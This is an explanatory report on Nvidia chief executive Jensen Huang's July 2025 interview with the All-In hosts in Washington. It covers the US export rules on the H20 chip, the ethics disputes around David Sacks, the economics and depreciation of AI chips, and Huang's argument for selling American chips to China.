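# Jensen Huang's conversation with the All-In hosts at the "Winning the AI Race" summit, July 2025

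## The summit, its hosts and the chip export rules in July 2025

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing. On 23 July 2025 he talked for about 21 minutes with the hosts of *All-In*, a podcast in which four investors discuss technology, markets and politics. They spoke before a live audience in Washington at "Winning the AI Race", a one-day summit where President Donald Trump launched his administration's AI policy. One of the hosts was also Trump's adviser on AI at the time. Huang argued that AI creates jobs, that Nvidia's chips hold their value for years, that America needs more factories and more energy, and that the whole world, including China, should run its AI on American technology. Nvidia had a financial interest in every one of these points.

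### Nvidia and its chips in mid-2025

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for video games. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once, whereas a computer's central processor works quickly through a few complicated ones. Games need GPUs because the computer must work out the colour of every point on the screen many times a second. Neural networks turned out to need them too, because training and running an AI model largely involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, and a GPU can split that work among thousands of small units.

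AI companies buy GPUs in large numbers. Shortly before Huang came on stage, Chase Lochmiller, who runs the data-centre builder Crusoe, described a single site with 400,000 Nvidia GPUs that draws more than 1.2 gigawatts of power, according to the machine-generated transcript in Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 3*.

Nvidia releases its data-centre chips in generations. The Hopper generation, which dates from 2022, includes the H100, H200 and H20. The H100 was for some years the industry's standard chip for training models, and the H200 has more and faster memory. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. By mid-2025 the next generation, Blackwell, was in full-scale production. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for its GPUs, and much of the networking equipment that connects the chips.

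Most of Nvidia's revenue came from AI. For the three months to 27 April 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier, and net income of $18.8 billion. Data centres brought in $39.1 billion of that revenue, compared with $3.8 billion from gaming, the company's original business. In July, about two weeks before the summit, Nvidia became the first company to reach a market value of $4 trillion.

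### The event and the AI Action Plan

The summit took place in the Andrew Mellon Auditorium, a neoclassical hall where Franklin Roosevelt announced military conscription in 1940. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, described white plush chairs, American flags, patriotic music, videos of giant data centres and an audience of several hundred. The All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of American legislators and technology investors, hosted the event. Sacks, of All-In, advised the White House on AI, and Trump had nominated Jacob Helberg, a co-founder of the forum, to a senior economic post at the State Department. Helberg told Axios the week before that the event would highlight the administration's efforts to make the United States "the undisputed world leader" in AI.

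The government speakers included Vice President JD Vance and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office. The industry speakers included Lisa Su, chief executive of Nvidia's rival AMD; James Litinsky of the rare-earths company MP Materials; and Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail. Axios did not list Huang among the executives in its advance notice, though his company was the largest represented on stage. Trump gave the keynote, in which he talked about Huang and Nvidia, and signed three executive orders. Goldman wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (2025) that the speech ran so long she missed her train home.

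The occasion for all this was the AI Action Plan, a document of 28 pages that the White House published the same day. Trump had ordered it in January, with a deadline of 180 days, and had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another former venture capitalist on the White House staff, led the work. In the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration grouped more than 90 recommended federal actions under three pillars:

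- **Innovation.** Federal agencies should remove rules that slow AI development, and the government should use language models free of what the administration regards as ideological bias.
- **Infrastructure.** The country should build more data centres and supply more energy to run them.
- **International diplomacy and security.** The United States should export its AI technology to approved countries while limiting China's access to it.

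These were mostly proposals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the plan was limited to the powers of the federal government and dealt mainly with the near term. The three executive orders put parts of it into effect immediately. One was meant to speed up permits for data centres, another to promote exports of complete American AI systems, and the third to keep "woke" AI models out of federal agencies.

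### David Sacks's two roles

David Sacks made his name at the payments company PayPal and later founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He hosts All-In with Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Friedberg. In 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his home in San Francisco, and after the election Trump made him the White House "AI and crypto czar". Formally he was a special government employee, a status Congress created to let outside experts serve the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private work. He took no salary, kept his stake in Craft and continued to record the podcast.

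That arrangement needed ethics waivers, which explain why the government wants an adviser despite the adviser's investments. Sacks sold some holdings, including Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. He and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked the usual objective analysis. Sacks replied on All-In that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them and that he had divested "hundreds of millions of dollars" in positions at a cost to himself. Members of Congress had also asked whether he was keeping to his 130-day limit, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Stansbury,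 Members of Congress Launch Investigation into Trump Crypto & AI Czar’s Ethics Conflicts* (2025).

The summit itself became part of the dispute four months later, when the New York Times published an investigation on 30 November 2025 headlined "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". Its reporters had seen a proposal in which All-In asked sponsors for $1 million each. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Top Tech Goon Uses White House Gig to Promote His Podcast* reported that the money would buy access to a private reception and other benefits at a gathering of Trump and "leading A.I. innovators". All-In had planned to host alone, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a second host so that the event would not amount to a government endorsement of the podcast. The Hill and Valley Forum co-hosted the event.

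Sacks rejected the whole article. In a post on X he accused the Times of having "strung together a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline", and he published a letter that his defamation lawyers had sent to the paper before it printed the story. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims* (2025) includes his reply and the Times's response that it stood by its reporting. According to TheWrap, the lawyers argued that the paper had falsely implied that All-In sought financial gain from hosting the summit. They also said that Sacks had given up any podcast revenue from AI or crypto companies. The $1 million figure is fairly solid because it comes from a written document. The two sides dispute the purpose of the money, and a request to sponsors does not by itself establish that anybody made a profit.

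According to The Block, the Times also made two allegations directly related to Nvidia's business, that Sacks had pushed to ease restrictions on chip exports and that he had taken part in a large deal to supply AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia had listed a planned computing cluster in Abu Dhabi among its achievements that spring. Sacks's lawyers denied any improper relationship between him and Huang, and said the Times had removed from its draft a claim about a dinner between the two men that never happened. Huang was a guest of a podcast whose co-host was involved in the rules on what Nvidia could sell abroad, though none of this shows that Sacks shaped the interview of 23 July.

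Sacks has since left the White House staff. Basu (2026) reported in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that by September 2026 Sacks was co-chair of the president's science council and Friedberg was a member. That month Huang was again on an All-In stage and interrupted his live interview to take a phone call from Trump.

### The H20 and the export rules

US export controls bar companies from selling certain goods to certain countries, or require a government licence to do so. The Biden administration applied such rules to advanced AI chips in 2022 and tightened them in 2023, according to NBC Miami. It wanted to keep China from assembling the computing power for the most capable AI, especially for military use. The rules covered only chips above certain technical thresholds, so Nvidia could design chips that fell below them. The one it was selling to China at the start of 2025 was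 the H20. The analyst Richard Windsor put the H20's computing throughput at about 14% of that of Nvidia's high-end Hopper chip, according to Mobile World Live.

A chip's usefulness for AI depends on its memory speed as well as its throughput. When a language model generates an answer, the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, so fast memory, which the H20 had, can make up for slow arithmetic. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, Hong Kong and Macau, to countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies with headquarters or parent companies in any of those places. According to the Nvidia filing that TipRanks quotes, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, or a combination of the two. The controls also applied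 to AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

The official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes one group's assessment that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the existing rules on supercomputers. Huang had long complained that the controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, as Fortune (2025) noted that August. He did not mention export controls on stage in July.

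Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the April decision, about a tenth of its total revenue for the quarter. The decision kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion, and it expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter. Nvidia also had to take a charge against earnings for the lost value of goods it had bought or promised to buy. It had designed the H20 mainly for China, and Windsor thought the chip unlikely to sell elsewhere. The company first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion and later booked $4.5 billion. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 61.0%, and would have been 71.3% without the charge.

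The government then changed course. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again, that the US government had assured it of the licences, and that it hoped to begin deliveries soon. When Huang spoke with the All-In hosts nine days later, Nvidia could not yet ship the chips. The president was due to speak in the same hall.

### What the hosts asked

The conversation begins at 43:26 in the third part of All-In's recording of the summit, after the interviews with Litinsky, Su and Lochmiller. A little over a minute of greetings and jokes about clothes comes first. The hosts then put these questions to him:

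| Start | Subject |
|---|---|
| 44:44 | Whether AI destroys jobs or creates them, and how Nvidia allocates scarce chips among rival customers |
| 49:02 | How long the chips last, and what becomes of them after five years or more |
| 51:10 | Elon Musk's target of computing capacity equal to 50 million H100s within five years |
| 53:27 | Whether the United States is equipped to manufacture chips at home |
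| 55:47 | Which advantages America has that other countries lack |
| 57:20 | Whether robots and other machines will one day use more chips than data centres do |
| 59:05 | How great a threat the Chinese AI laboratories are |
| 1:01:43 | Why AI researchers now command pay of up to a billion dollars |
| 1:03:33 | Whether Huang hands out extra stock to employees who do well |

No host asked about the H20 licences, although they were the most pressing matter between Nvidia and the government that week. Before answering the question on jobs, Huang joked that he had written off $5 billion worth of Hoppers and that anybody who wanted some extras should give him a call. He was almost certainly referring to the H20 charge. The hosts did not follow up, and he went on to describe how Nvidia's engineers use AI.

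No one asked about AI safety either. This fit the day, which Goldman called a victory lap for the "accelerationists", people who want to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible. In her view, they had almost entirely displaced those who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden. The hosts chose the subjects, so the omissions don't show what Huang thought about either matter. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, came up only once, when a host asked how likely the Chinese laboratories were to reach it first.

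## How Huang explained the economics of AI chips

Huang spent about five minutes of the interview on how customers get Nvidia's chips and what they can earn from them. Together, his answers amounted to a case for buying the newest chips as soon as they come out while trusting the old ones to keep their value. These two ideas are in tension, because a much better new chip normally makes the old one worth less. In 2026 old chips did keep their value well, probably in large part because buyers could not get enough new ones.

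### How customers get chips

One host asked how Huang divides a limited supply of chips among people like Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman and still gets them all to like him. "Place a PO" (purchase order), he answered, according to the transcript in Speak. He said that when Hopper was new, demand grew too fast for Nvidia to keep up. Nvidia now shows its partners its product plans a year in advance, he said, so they can work out how much power, floor space and money to set aside. He described the process as orderly.

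A purchase order gets a customer into the queue but does not determine whom Nvidia serves first when orders exceed supply. Huang began to say "first in", perhaps intending "first in, first out", but he broke off and the hosts did not press him.

The question mattered more in 2026. By May, chip production was limiting how fast AI data centres could be built, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, three other companies make most of the fast memory, and TSMC then packages the chips and memory together. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research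 group that tracks the industry.

Suppliers expanded their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. But Asia Times (2026) reported that by January customers had already booked all of TSMC's advanced packaging for 2026, along with the output of the memory plants. In August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, said that orders for key components ran to 2028. *顶尖风投a16z*, by the Chinese journalist 董, reports that he had seen auctions for a few thousand GPUs last several days, with resellers asking four times the original price. Casado's firm was launching an AI infrastructure fund at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage.

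Huang has acknowledged that supply is limited across the industry. When asked what was holding it back in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (March 2026), he said, "You couldn't double anything, really." But he felt good about Nvidia's own supply, which it plans with a couple of hundred partners, and he most wanted others to prepare land, power and buildings faster. His account of an orderly process is plausible for the largest customers, who can commit billions of dollars a year ahead, but less so for a buyer who has to bid at auction.

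### What sets a data centre's revenue and cost

Huang was also asked what happens to these chips after year five, when Nvidia has released much better ones. He began with the rule that performance per watt equals revenue and performance per dollar equals cost. Performance per watt is how much computing a chip does for each watt of power. For a language model, the useful output is tokens, the small units of text that a model reads or produces. Companies usually price a model's use by the token.

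The reasoning behind the revenue half starts from the building. A data centre can draw only as much power as its grid connection and cooling allow. Within that limit, its output depends on how many tokens the chips make from each unit of energy, and customers pay by the token. This gives:

revenue = power × tokens per unit of energy × price per token

Huang's rule covers the first two terms and leaves out the price. To see why that matters, take a site with 100 megawatts for its chips, or 100 million joules of energy every second. Suppose the chips make one token from every ten joules, and the owner sells every token at $3 per million. These are round numbers for illustration. New chips then triple the output for the same power:

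| Case | Tokens per second | Price per million tokens | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips | 10 million | $3 | $946 million |
| New chips, price holds | 30 million | $3 | $2,838 million |
| New chips, price falls to a third | 30 million | $1 | $946 million |
| Old chips, price falls to a third | 10 million | $1 | $315 million |

Revenue triples only if the price holds. If competitors install the same chips and the price falls to a third, an owner who upgraded earns the same as before, while one who did not loses two-thirds of their revenue. The new chips may then still be worth buying, but to protect revenue rather than increase it.

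The cost half of the rule is sounder. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At a tenth of that, the 100-megawatt site costs $850 million a year, with the up-front cost spread over five years. The old chips make 315 trillion tokens in a year, so each million tokens costs about $2.70. If the new chips cost the same and make three times as many, the cost falls to 90 cents. The owner keeps that saving only as long as competition doesn't force it to lower prices.

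Prices have fallen very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a very hard science exam fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. Better chips alone cannot come close to offsetting either rate, since Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles roughly every 2.7 years.

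Putting the 13-fold decline straight into the formula would be a mistake, though. Part of the decline comes from smaller models and better software, which also let a site produce more answers from the same power. Roodman and Bye also measured the price of a fixed level of performance, whereas a data centre can move on to newer models that sell for more. They found that prices fall by 66% a quarter just after a new level of performance appears, and about half as fast two years later. They suggest this may be because AI companies can briefly charge a premium for the new level of performance. A data centre's revenue therefore depends on running models that customers will pay extra for, as well as on its chips.

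Huang made that assumption explicit in March 2026. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of his keynote at the company's annual conference, he divided the power of a one-gigawatt site equally among four grades of service, from free to premium, with prices such as $3, $6 and $45 per million tokens. On those terms, he calculated that Blackwell would earn five times as much as Hopper, and that the next generation, Vera Rubin, would earn five times as much as Blackwell. He called the example simplistic. It assumes that the price of each grade stays constant from one generation of chips to the next, which is in doubt.

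He also argued that a rival's inferior chip would be too expensive even if it were free, because the owner still has to pay for the building around it. He put the cost of an empty one-gigawatt site at about $40 billion, spread over 15 years. But the same day he told Stratechery that land, power and building come to about $15 to $17 billion of a total of $50 to $60 billion. By those figures, equipment makes up well over half the cost, so free chips would save the owner a lot of money.

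On the All-In stage, Huang's answer to falling prices was greater volume. He said Nvidia wanted to drive costs down so that models could "think" by generating millions of tokens for an answer instead of a thousand. Weekly token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose about 27-fold in a year, according to PyTorchKR's *a16z State of Markets II* (2026), a Korean summary of a16z's market charts. Such demand can support prices and justify new sites, but it does not increase the number of tokens a site can produce when it already uses all its power.

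### How long the chips keep their value

Huang then estimated the residual value of Hopper chips, the share of the original price that a used chip is still worth. He put it at 75 to 80% after one year, 65% after two and 50% after three. Companies usually use straight-line depreciation for equipment, subtracting an equal part of the purchase price every year. The host who asked had seen depreciation schedules of four or five years.

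| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's estimate for Hopper | 75–80% | 65% | 50% |
| Straight line over 4 years | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Straight line over 5 years | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Straight line over 6 years | 83% | 67% | 50% |

By the third year, Huang's estimate matches the six-year schedule. Large cloud companies also use six years in their accounts (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*), but sceptics put the figure at three.

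The best-known sceptic is Michael Burry, an investor who bets against overvalued shares. The Korean reporter 정 (2026) recounts in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Burry accused big technology companies in 2025 of inflating their earnings by depreciating AI chips over too many years. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips. If it depreciates them over six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it depreciates them over three, it records $20 billion a year. The cash spent is the same, but the six-year schedule makes profit look $10 billion higher in each of the first three years. If the chips turn out to be worthless after three years, the company must record the remaining $30 billion as a loss.

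Huang has defended the chips by citing what people will pay to rent them. In September 2026, according to 정, he described Nvidia's computing equipment on X as a durable, productive asset with high rental demand. In his March keynote, he said cloud prices for Ampere, the generation before Hopper, were rising about six years after Nvidia first shipped it.

The chips rarely break, so physical wear does not determine how long they stay useful. Zeoli cites an American research cluster with 448 A100s, which are Ampere chips, and 608 H100s. Its operators replaced six cards in total, over 895 days for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s. Google kept one older Nvidia chip running in its cloud until nine years after the chip's launch. Chips drop out of the most demanding work much sooner. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was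 3.9 years. After that, a chip has to make money from less demanding work, such as running smaller models.

Rents in 2026 mostly support Huang. H100 rents rose by about 30% between November 2025 and the spring, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. But they fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering strongly in April and May, according to a16z data reported in 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026). On 7 September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier, according to 정. In mid-October the transaction price was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The exact level is therefore uncertain, but the H100, on the market since 2022, plainly still had customers. Its rents were rising again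 in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

A used chip's resale price depends on all the rent it can still earn over its remaining life, minus running costs, and not just on its current rent. If a chip earned the same net income every year for six years and then nothing, it would be worth half its original price after three years, as Huang estimated. If rents were going to fall, it would be worth less. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that publishes rental prices, has some evidence on expectations. Ornn's estimated price for a five-year H100 contract is 60% of the one-month price, which implies that an hour in the fourth and fifth years would cost about 47% of today's rate. The A100's five-year price is 80% of its one-month price. Ornn's analysts produce these figures themselves,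 and nobody is obliged to trade at them.

Sales of used chips would be a more direct test, but the companies that rent out large fleets seldom sell them. The loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid the companies to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). CoreWeave's lenders negotiated straight-line depreciation over six years with no resale value at the end, so at least some people with money at risk have accepted roughly the curve that Huang described.

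Huang credited Nvidia's CUDA software for all this. Because so many developers keep improving the software, he said, Hopper's performance had risen fourfold since Nvidia first shipped it. Better software makes an old chip more useful, but many of the same improvements may also help newer chips, in which case the old chip becomes no more competitive with its replacement. The Economist and 정 attribute the high rents to a shortage of newer chips. That explanation fits the timing better, since CUDA was just as programmable early in the year, when rents were falling.

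It also resolves the conflict between his two arguments. Huang claimed in March that Blackwell generates 35 times as many tokens per watt as Hopper. That figure is for a favourable workload, and Epoch AI found only about a threefold gain in raw arithmetic per watt between the A100 and Blackwell's B200. Still, an owner with limited power would have little reason to keep Hopper chips if replacing them gave anything close to 35 times the output. Owners keep them because they cannot get enough replacements or because they have power to spare. Burry's criticism could look much stronger once supply catches up, or if demand for AI falls.

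### Musk's 50 million chips and the size of the build-out

Elon Musk had posted that his company xAI was aiming for the equivalent of 50 million H100s within five years, and the host next asked what this meant in layman's terms and how it would affect Nvidia. Huang described the "AI factory", his name for a data centre whose product is tokens, but never discussed the number. He argued that a company writes ordinary software once and can then copy it at almost no cost, whereas AI has to produce every answer afresh. The world would therefore need an industry for producing tokens, he said, much as it once had to build up energy production, which he thought had peaked at about 30% of the economy.

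Huang is right that every answer from a model requires new computation. His comparison with energy is less exact, because kilowatt-hours are interchangeable, while tokens from a small model and from the best model differ greatly in value, as his own price grades imply. His argument also doesn't show how large the token industry will become.

Musk's target of 50 million H100-equivalents is enormous for one company, but power does not rule it out. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, and one newer chip can count for several. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50 million actual H100s would need up to 35 gigawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. All the world's AI data centres together had a capacity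 of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips released in 2030 would deliver Musk's total with between four and five gigawatts, though a real fleet would include older chips and need more.

Huang ended by estimating that the industry as a whole was "a couple of" hundred billion dollars, perhaps a few hundred billion, into a "multi-trillion dollar infrastructure build out". The machine-generated transcript in Speak then has the words "per year" under his name, but they could easily be a host's interjection. If they are Huang's, he was forecasting several trillion dollars every year, which is far more than several trillion in total.

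His starting figure was reasonable. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone was running at about $156 billion a year in early 2025, based on the quarter that ended in April. Spending has since grown quickly. According to PyTorchKR, the five largest technology companies were on course for $777 billion of capital spending in 2026, and analysts expected more than $1 trillion a year from 2027. Not all of that is for AI, but at this pace total spending would reach several trillion dollars within a few years. Annual spending would have to at least double again to reach several trillion. The companies may struggle to pay for that out of their own earnings. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026.

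## China and the case for selling American chips

Late in the interview, a host asked how great a threat the Chinese AI laboratories were, and whether they might be the first to reach artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The host said people had almost conceded the race twice that year, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January and when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July. Huang called the question excellent but talked instead about which chips the Chinese models run on. He did not say who would reach superintelligence first or how far behind the Chinese were.

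### The argument from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

Huang began by praising the Chinese laboratories, which he said lead the world in open models, according to the transcript in Speak. An open model is one that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. He named DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as the top three, and called DeepSeek's release a great win for the United States. Investors had reacted badly to it in January, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

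His first reason was a thought experiment. Suppose DeepSeek had run only on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and Qwen and Kimi only on other non-American technology. Put in order, his argument went like this:

1. Chinese laboratories make the most advanced open models, and people have downloaded the top three hundreds of millions of times.
2. Tomorrow's industries will grow out of today's start-ups, which need open models.
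3. These models run on American technology, but they might not have.
4. A computing platform wins because of its developers.
5. Half of the world's developers are in China.
6. The "American tech stack", his term for American chips and the software that runs AI on them, must therefore be the world's standard if America is to win the AI race.

The host used "first" to mean first to superintelligence, whereas Huang concluded that winning means the world builds on American technology. The United States could win in Huang's sense without being first to superintelligence, for example if a Chinese laboratory trained the first superintelligent model on Nvidia chips.

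His second reason was that DeepSeek had made reasoning more efficient. He said older models answered in one shot, largely from what they had memorised and generalised in training, whereas the new ones had also learned to reason through a problem. If each step uses little energy, a model can reason for longer. Investors in the January sell-off expected efficient models to need fewer chips, but Huang was betting that people would respond to the efficiency by using much more reasoning. That would be good for Nvidia whichever country the model came from, so it adds little to the case about China.

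The developer figure is the weakest part of the argument. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, counts more developers in the United States and in India than in China. It undercounts Chinese programmers, many of whom use domestic sites, but probably not by enough to make them half of the world's total. Huang may have been thinking of a different number. Earlier in 2025 he had said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and he repeated this in December in an interview at a Washington think tank, CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). That claim has better support. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of the top AI researchers at a leading conference in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. But the claim is about where researchers come from, and only 28% of the top group worked in China. By April 2026 Huang was saying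 on the Dwarkesh Podcast that half of AI *developers* are in China. His argument requires only that China have a large share, which it certainly does.

### The missing step

Huang never said on stage that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China, and he alluded to the export rules only in his joke about the written-off Hoppers. But the number of developers in China supports his conclusion mainly if they can get American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made that connection on CNBC a week before, when he defended the return of the H20 by arguing that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

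Getting from a worldwide standard to sales in China takes at least three further assumptions:

- Chinese developers write mainly for the chips they can buy, so that losing Nvidia's would push them to Huawei's.
- Beijing will let them go on buying American chips.
- The benefit to America of keeping them on its platform is greater than the help its chips give to Chinese AI.

The AI Action Plan, published the same day, supports Huang's conclusion but not the missing step. The administration proposed exporting the full American stack, from hardware to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that countries America failed to supply would turn to its rivals, which is close to Huang's reasoning. But it also called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, and recommended chip features that verify location and closer work with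 the intelligence agencies to catch diverted chips. The administration also wanted America to have leading open models, while Huang was content, at least in this answer, for the best open models to be Chinese as long as they ran on American chips.

Huang completed the argument at CSIS in December 2025, where he listed his priorities in order: keep sensitive technology from adversaries, give American companies the best chips first, then compete everywhere. He said America had conceded the world's second-largest technology market without setting Chinese AI back, and that China would now build a complete stack of its own and export it. Nvidia had plenty to gain from a change of policy. On an earnings call in 2025, Huang had put China's AI market at $50 billion, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report.

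### Whether chip sales relieve a Chinese bottleneck

Critics reject the third assumption. They argue that China has the researchers and electricity for frontier AI but lacks computing power, so every advanced chip America sells relieves its main shortage. In an interview with Huang, Dwarkesh Patel cited a comparison by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who likened the sales to Boeing boasting that it made the casings of nuclear missiles sold to North Korea. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Amodei has an interest here too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

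Patel spelled out the argument in April 2026. Export controls keep China from buying the machines that print the smallest circuits, so its factories were limited to an older 7-nanometre process. By some estimates, it could produce about a tenth as much computing power as America had. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security holes in software. Because Anthropic built such a model first, it could hold it back for a month while American companies repaired their systems. More chips would help a Chinese laboratory reach that level sooner and run more copies of its model, and a million copies hacking automatically would be more dangerous than a thousand.

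Huang replied that China already had enough. It could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, because it had abundant energy and empty data centres. He said a 7-nanometre chip is roughly equivalent to a Hopper, and companies had trained most current models on Hoppers. He added that better algorithms had contributed more to AI than hardware, and that China had many of the people who invent them. To keep AI from being used for attacks, he preferred talks between American and Chinese researchers.

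His point about energy fits what he said in July, when he tied a data centre's revenue to performance per watt, which matters most when power is scarce. But energy can't make up for chips that haven't been made. When Patel asked whether China could make enough, Huang answered that Huawei had just had the largest year in its history and had shipped millions. Patel put Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of an H200 in computing throughput, memory and bandwidth. Huang said that Chinese companies use twice as many, but that raises the number of chips China has to produce. Later in the interview, Huang said that America had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which fits Patel's account better than Huang's own claim that China has "plenty".

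Huang's position also contains a tension that Patel had begun to point out. Huang said that Chinese chips were good enough to make possible the dangers Patel described, but that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's because they were better. If Huawei's chips are nearly as useful, selling Nvidia's does little harm, but Chinese developers have little reason to stay with Nvidia. Much better Nvidia chips may well keep those developers loyal, but they also give Chinese laboratories something they lack.

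Huang and Patel disagree partly because they are considering different periods. Huang said at CSIS that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30%. As an illustration only, if China's supply of computing power started at Patel's figure of one-tenth of America's and both grew at those rates, taking 25% for America, China's supply relative to America's would grow by a factor of 1.6 a year and catch up in about five years. That is too late to matter for Patel, who was worried about the next few years, but soon for Huang, who wants to keep selling chips to the world for decades.

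Many critics in Congress start instead with the military danger. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December 2026 that she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The chip shortage gives critics another argument. The H200 needs the same kinds of advanced packaging and fast memory as newer Nvidia chips, so production for China can leave fewer chips for American buyers. The Trump administration later acknowledged this problem by making adequate domestic supply a condition of H200 sales.

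### A DeepSeek that runs on Huawei

Huang returned to his thought experiment in April, saying it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. Patel asked why, since engineers can adapt an open model to other chips. American laboratories do this routinely. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs and on chips from Amazon and Google. Huang answered that adapting a model takes a lot of work, and that buyers in the Middle East or the global south would choose whatever ran best out of the box. He has a point about small users, who can't rewrite low-level software. But one team can adapt a popular open model and publish the result for everybody.

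DeepSeek's open models can already run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huang feared more than compatibility. On stage he imagined a DeepSeek model that ran only on Huawei's chips, and in April he imagined one optimised for them, which would put Nvidia's chips at a disadvantage.

The interviewer at Stratechery shared his premise about open models, remarking in March 2026 that Meta seemed to have fallen off and that the alternatives were mostly Chinese. Huang had said at CSIS that the leading American models were about six months ahead overall but that China was "way ahead" on open source. Chinese developers have continued to use Nvidia chips, some bought legally, some rented abroad and some smuggled, and nobody knows how well they would have done with only Huawei's. Their success with open models therefore does not show that the export controls have failed or that China can do without Nvidia.

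### Sales to China after the summit

Nvidia got the H20 licences it was waiting for in July, but Trump said in August 2025 that it and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales in return. By then Beijing was the bigger obstacle. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia described its H20 sales for the quarter to October as insignificant. Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia must be the first company in history that both sides had banned.

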